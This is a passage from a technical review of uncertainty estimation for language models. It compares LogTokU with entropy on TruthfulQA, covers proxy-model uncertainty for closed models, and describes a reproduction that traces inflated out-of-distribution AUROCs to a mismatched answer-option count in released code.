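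They also prove that a training step never lowers the sum of the $K$ largest logits, provided the correct token is among them. In the proof, the increase equals the learning rate times the probability of all tokens outside that group, which weakens their conclusion. Their example compares a question the model has seen 3 times with one it has seen 3,000 times, both with the same three answers in equal shares. Once the model puts almost all its probability on those three answers, further examples hardly raise the sum, so most of the 3,000 would add almost no evidence. The proof also adjusts the logits directly, whereas training a real model adjusts weights that affect many outputs.

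The shared level could still happen to be lower on inputs unfamiliar to the model, and that correlation would be useful. In the graph benchmarks, an ordinary network's largest raw output detected unfamiliar items well. Experiments are needed to tell whether the same is true of language models.

### How LogTokU compares with entropy

The main test used TruthfulQA, whose questions invite answers based on common false beliefs. Ma and colleagues scored each answer by its 25 least reliable tokens and measured how well the scores separated wrong answers from right ones. They judged correctness in two ways, by an answer's similarity to a reference text and by asking another language model. The table gives the AUROCs.

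| Model | Entropy, text similarity | LogTokU, text similarity | Entropy, model as judge | LogTokU, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.553 | 0.591 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.725 | 0.798 | 0.590 | 0.619 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.691 | 0.718 | 0.563 | 0.567 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.686 | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.662 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.665 | 0.736 | 0.583 | 0.611 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.640 | 0.697 | 0.553 | 0.610 |

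LogTokU beats entropy in all twelve comparisons, which is evidence that the level of the logits carries some information in these models. Its average lead is 0.055 when answers are graded by text similarity but only 0.028 when a model grades them, and neither LogTokU nor entropy does well under the model's grading. The lead also depends on how the token scores are combined. For Llama 2 13B, with text similarity, it shrinks from 0.073 to 0.003 when the scores are averaged over all tokens instead of the worst 25.

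A second test used EU on its own. The models labelled the emotions in tweets, which can express more than one, and added a second label depending on an uncertainty score. A correct second label gained a point, and a wrong one could lose the point already earned. For Llama 2 13B, always giving one label scored 74.2, always giving two scored 73.7, using entropy to decide scored 74.9, and using EU scored 86.2. On the other five models, EU beat the best alternative by 1.6 to 6.6 points.

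The baselines in that test are hard to interpret, however. As Ma and colleagues describe them, the probability baseline adds a second label when the model is confident, while the entropy baseline adds one when the model is unsure. At most one of these rules can be correct for a given task. Low entropy also tends to mean that one label dominates, which is a poor reason to add another. A comparison with the second label's own probability would have been more natural.

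According to Ma and colleagues, LogTokU doesn't work on models that don't reveal their logits, which include most commercial models, or on distilled models, which are trained to copy a larger model's output probabilities. They believe a distilled model's logits no longer reflect the strength of evidence.

### Judging a closed model through a small one

Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on LogTokU, address the first limitation in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*. They use a small open model, the proxy, to estimate the uncertainty of a closed model's answers. They send the closed model about 100 prompts, half of them from the evaluation datasets, and keep ten mutually consistent answers to each. The proxy, usually a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, learns to predict these answers token by token. Meanwhile,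 a second network learns to distinguish the proxy's answers from the closed model's, and the proxy is rewarded when this network mistakes its answers for the closed model's.

To judge a new answer, they feed the question and the closed model's answer to the proxy and record the proxy's logits at each token. They then set negative logits to zero and compute AU and EU with the LogTokU formulas. Ma and colleagues had said that LogTokU could not handle distilled models. The proxy is a distilled model, though it learns from sampled text rather than from output probabilities.

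For GPT-4, the AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.808 on TruthfulQA, 0.699 on biomedical questions (BioASQ) and 0.689 on trivia (TriviaQA). The best competing methods, which need several answers to each question, reached 0.661, 0.658 and 0.576. For two open models, Cui and colleagues could also compare the proxy with scores from the models' own outputs.

| Model that answered | Questions | Its own entropy | Its own LogTokU | Proxy |
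|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | TruthfulQA | 0.673 | 0.722 | 0.802 |
| Llama 2 70B | BioASQ | 0.597 | 0.590 | 0.705 |
| Llama 2 70B | TriviaQA | 0.593 | 0.644 | 0.650 |
| Qwen3-32B | TruthfulQA | 0.659 | 0.660 | 0.748 |
| Qwen3-32B | BioASQ | 0.647 | 0.645 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-32B | TriviaQA | 0.666 | 0.752 | 0.694 |

The two middle columns extend the earlier comparison to new models and questions. LogTokU scores clearly higher than entropy in three rows and about the same in the other three. Most of these scores have a stated margin of error of around 0.04, so only LogTokU's lead on Qwen3's trivia answers looks reliable.

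Surprisingly, evaluating Llama 2 70B's answers with a small model works better than using Llama 2 70B's own logits. A control experiment by Cui and colleagues suggests why. They tested the proxy before distillation, when it had not been trained on the larger models' answers. On TruthfulQA, it scored 0.780 for Llama 2 70B, 0.723 for Qwen3-32B and 0.778 for GPT-4. Distillation raised these scores by only 0.021 to 0.030.

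So most of the signal comes from how the proxy, an independent model, responds to the question and answer, rather than from anything it learned about the model it is evaluating. The score can still be useful as a second opinion, but it doesn't measure GPT-4's missing evidence. A high score could just mean that the smaller proxy lacks information that GPT-4 has. The main comparison also omits the proxy's entropy, which would show whether treating its logits as evidence adds anything.

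### A fifth answer that did not exist

The other approach, fine-tuning for evidence, has been checked more closely. McNamara tried to reproduce the results of Li and colleagues with Llama 3 8B, once with their released code and once with an independent implementation. The calibration results were reproduced reasonably well. With the released code, the bottleneck version had an accuracy of 88.2% and a calibration gap of 3.1 points. The AUROCs for unfamiliar questions were close to the published values with the released code, but far from them with the independent implementation.

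The cause was a difference in the number of answer options. The released code scored OpenBookQA with four options and the ARC questions with five, although 7,750 of the 7,787 ARC questions have exactly four. The five-option setting seems to come from the code for an earlier method, Laplace-LoRA, and also appears in the code for a later one, C-LoRA. CommonsenseQA does have five options, so its setting was correct, but comparing it with a four-option dataset caused the same problem.

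Vacuity is $K/S$, and the extra option raised $K$ for the unfamiliar questions only. If $S$ stays the same, each of their vacuities increases by a quarter. Suppose three familiar questions have vacuities of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, and three unfamiliar ones have the same values, so the AUROC is 0.5. Multiplying the unfamiliar questions' vacuities by 5/4 gives 0.125, 0.1375 and 0.15, which are all higher than any of the familiar ones, and the AUROC becomes 1. The error distorts the AUROC more when the original vacuities are closer together.

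McNamara then rescored the same questions with four options. For CommonsenseQA this meant dropping the questions whose correct answer was the fifth option, so its row in the table also reflects a change of questions. The released code correctly scored MMLU Math, a set of school and university mathematics questions, and McNamara introduced the error there to see its effect. The table gives the AUROC of vacuity with the released code.

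| Unfamiliar questions | Standard, five options | Standard, four options | Bottleneck, five options | Bottleneck, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | 0.866 | 0.601 | 0.967 | 0.670 |
| ARC-E | 0.855 | 0.546 | 0.961 | 0.596 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.873 | 0.650 | 0.941 | 0.597 |
| MMLU Math | 0.951 | 0.918 | 0.979 | 0.865 |

The independent implementation shows the same pattern. On ARC-E, correcting the count lowers the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.494 for standard training and from 0.972 to 0.545 for bottleneck training. Under bottleneck training, the wrong count made ARC-E look slightly easier to detect than mathematics (0.972 against 0.939), but with the correct count it is much harder (0.545 against 0.723).

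A short proof shows that the mismatch is to blame, and not the larger number itself. Suppose every question, familiar or not, gets $m$ extra options with no evidence. Each has a Dirichlet parameter of 1, so $S$ grows by $m$. Since $S = K/u$, the new vacuity is

$$u' = \frac{K + m}{S + m} = \frac{u\,(K + m)}{K + m u}$$

This is the same strictly increasing function of $u$ for every question, so the order of the questions and the AUROC cannot change. McNamara confirmed this on ARC-C with the independent implementation and standard training. Counting six options for the unfamiliar questions alone raised the AUROC from 0.581 to 0.898, and counting eight raised it to 0.926. Counting six or eight for both sets left it at 0.581.

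The proof covers only empty options added by the scorer, so it doesn't show that a dataset with five real options is comparable to one with four. The letters also stand for different answers in every question. Part of any difference in vacuity between two datasets may therefore come from the format of the questions.

### Other scores under the same error

The error in the released code affected scores based on the projected probabilities as well as the numerator of the vacuity, because the fifth option carried the model's real evidence for the letter E. Suppose the parameters for a question are 37, 1, 1 and 1, so the vacuity is 0.10 and the largest probability is 0.925. Adding even an empty fifth option, with a parameter of 1, raises the vacuity to 0.122 and lowers the largest probability to 0.902. Normalised entropy, the entropy divided by its maximum $\log_2 K$, is meant to make different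 numbers of options comparable, but it also rises, from 0.252 to 0.283.

In the next table, each cell gives the AUROC with five options and then with four, again for the released code.

| Unfamiliar questions and training | Vacuity | Largest probability | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, standard | 0.855, 0.546 | 0.871, 0.547 | 0.827, 0.547 |
| ARC-E, bottleneck | 0.961, 0.596 | 0.933, 0.595 | 0.906, 0.595 |
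| MMLU Math, standard | 0.951, 0.918 | 0.950, 0.912 | 0.941, 0.913 |
| MMLU Math, bottleneck | 0.979, 0.865 | 0.961, 0.914 | 0.955, 0.916 |

In the independent implementation, the error on ARC and MMLU Math affected only the $K$ in the vacuity formula. The four probabilities did not change, so neither did the largest probability or the normalised entropy. Normalisation therefore helps with this version of the mistake but not with the one in the published code. McNamara recommends matching the number of options and reporting it for both datasets.

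The corrected figures also allow a fair comparison of vacuity with entropy, because both come from the same outputs. On ARC-E, the results for the two measures are almost identical. This would be expected if nearly all the evidence supports a single option. When all of it does, the largest probability for four options is exactly $1 - \tfrac{3}{4}u$, which ranks the questions just as vacuity does. With the bottleneck, vacuity detects mathematics questions less well than entropy does.

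McNamara repeated the independent experiment with a second model, Qwen3.5-9B. On ARC-E, the correction lowered vacuity's AUROC from 0.863 to 0.376 for standard training and from 0.985 to 0.406 with the bottleneck. Values below 0.5 mean that the model was less uncertain about the supposedly unfamiliar questions than about the familiar ones, which may be sensible because the unfamiliar questions are the easy half of ARC. On MMLU Math, the bottleneck version's AUROC was 0.717 for vacuity and 0.925 for normalised entropy. In the 24 corrected comparisons across both models and both implementations, vacuity never beat normalised entropy by more than 0.025.

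### What the correction leaves standing

Vacuity still detects a large change of subject. Its corrected AUROCs of 0.918 and 0.865 on mathematics are well above chance, and standard training on Qwen gives 0.881. McNamara suggests that ARC is too similar to OpenBookQA to count as unfamiliar, since both are sets of general science questions. A weak result on ARC may therefore be due more to the choice of test than to vacuity itself.

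McNamara also argues that the error does not affect the ranking of methods within a paper, because each paper applied the same setting to every method. The corrected results partly support this. On both ARC sets, the bottleneck version stays ahead of standard training. On CommonsenseQA, it falls from 0.068 ahead to 0.053 behind, although the questions there also changed.

The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is more doubtful, because the same setting may not affect every method equally. An evidential network gives any added option a parameter of at least 1, which takes probability from the others. In a softmax network, an added option with a low logit takes almost none. Li and colleagues reported that using the largest probability to detect ARC-E gave an AUROC of 0.581 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.881 with the bottleneck. McNamara's corrected figure for the bottleneck is 0.595, so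 most of that lead may have come from the extra option. Rescoring an ordinary network would settle the question, but McNamara did not do this.

The corrected levels are uncertain because each comes from a single training run. For the bottleneck version on MMLU Math, the two implementations gave 0.865 and 0.723 with the same model, data and settings. The drops on ARC are more certain than the levels because each compares two ways of scoring the same questions with the same trained network.
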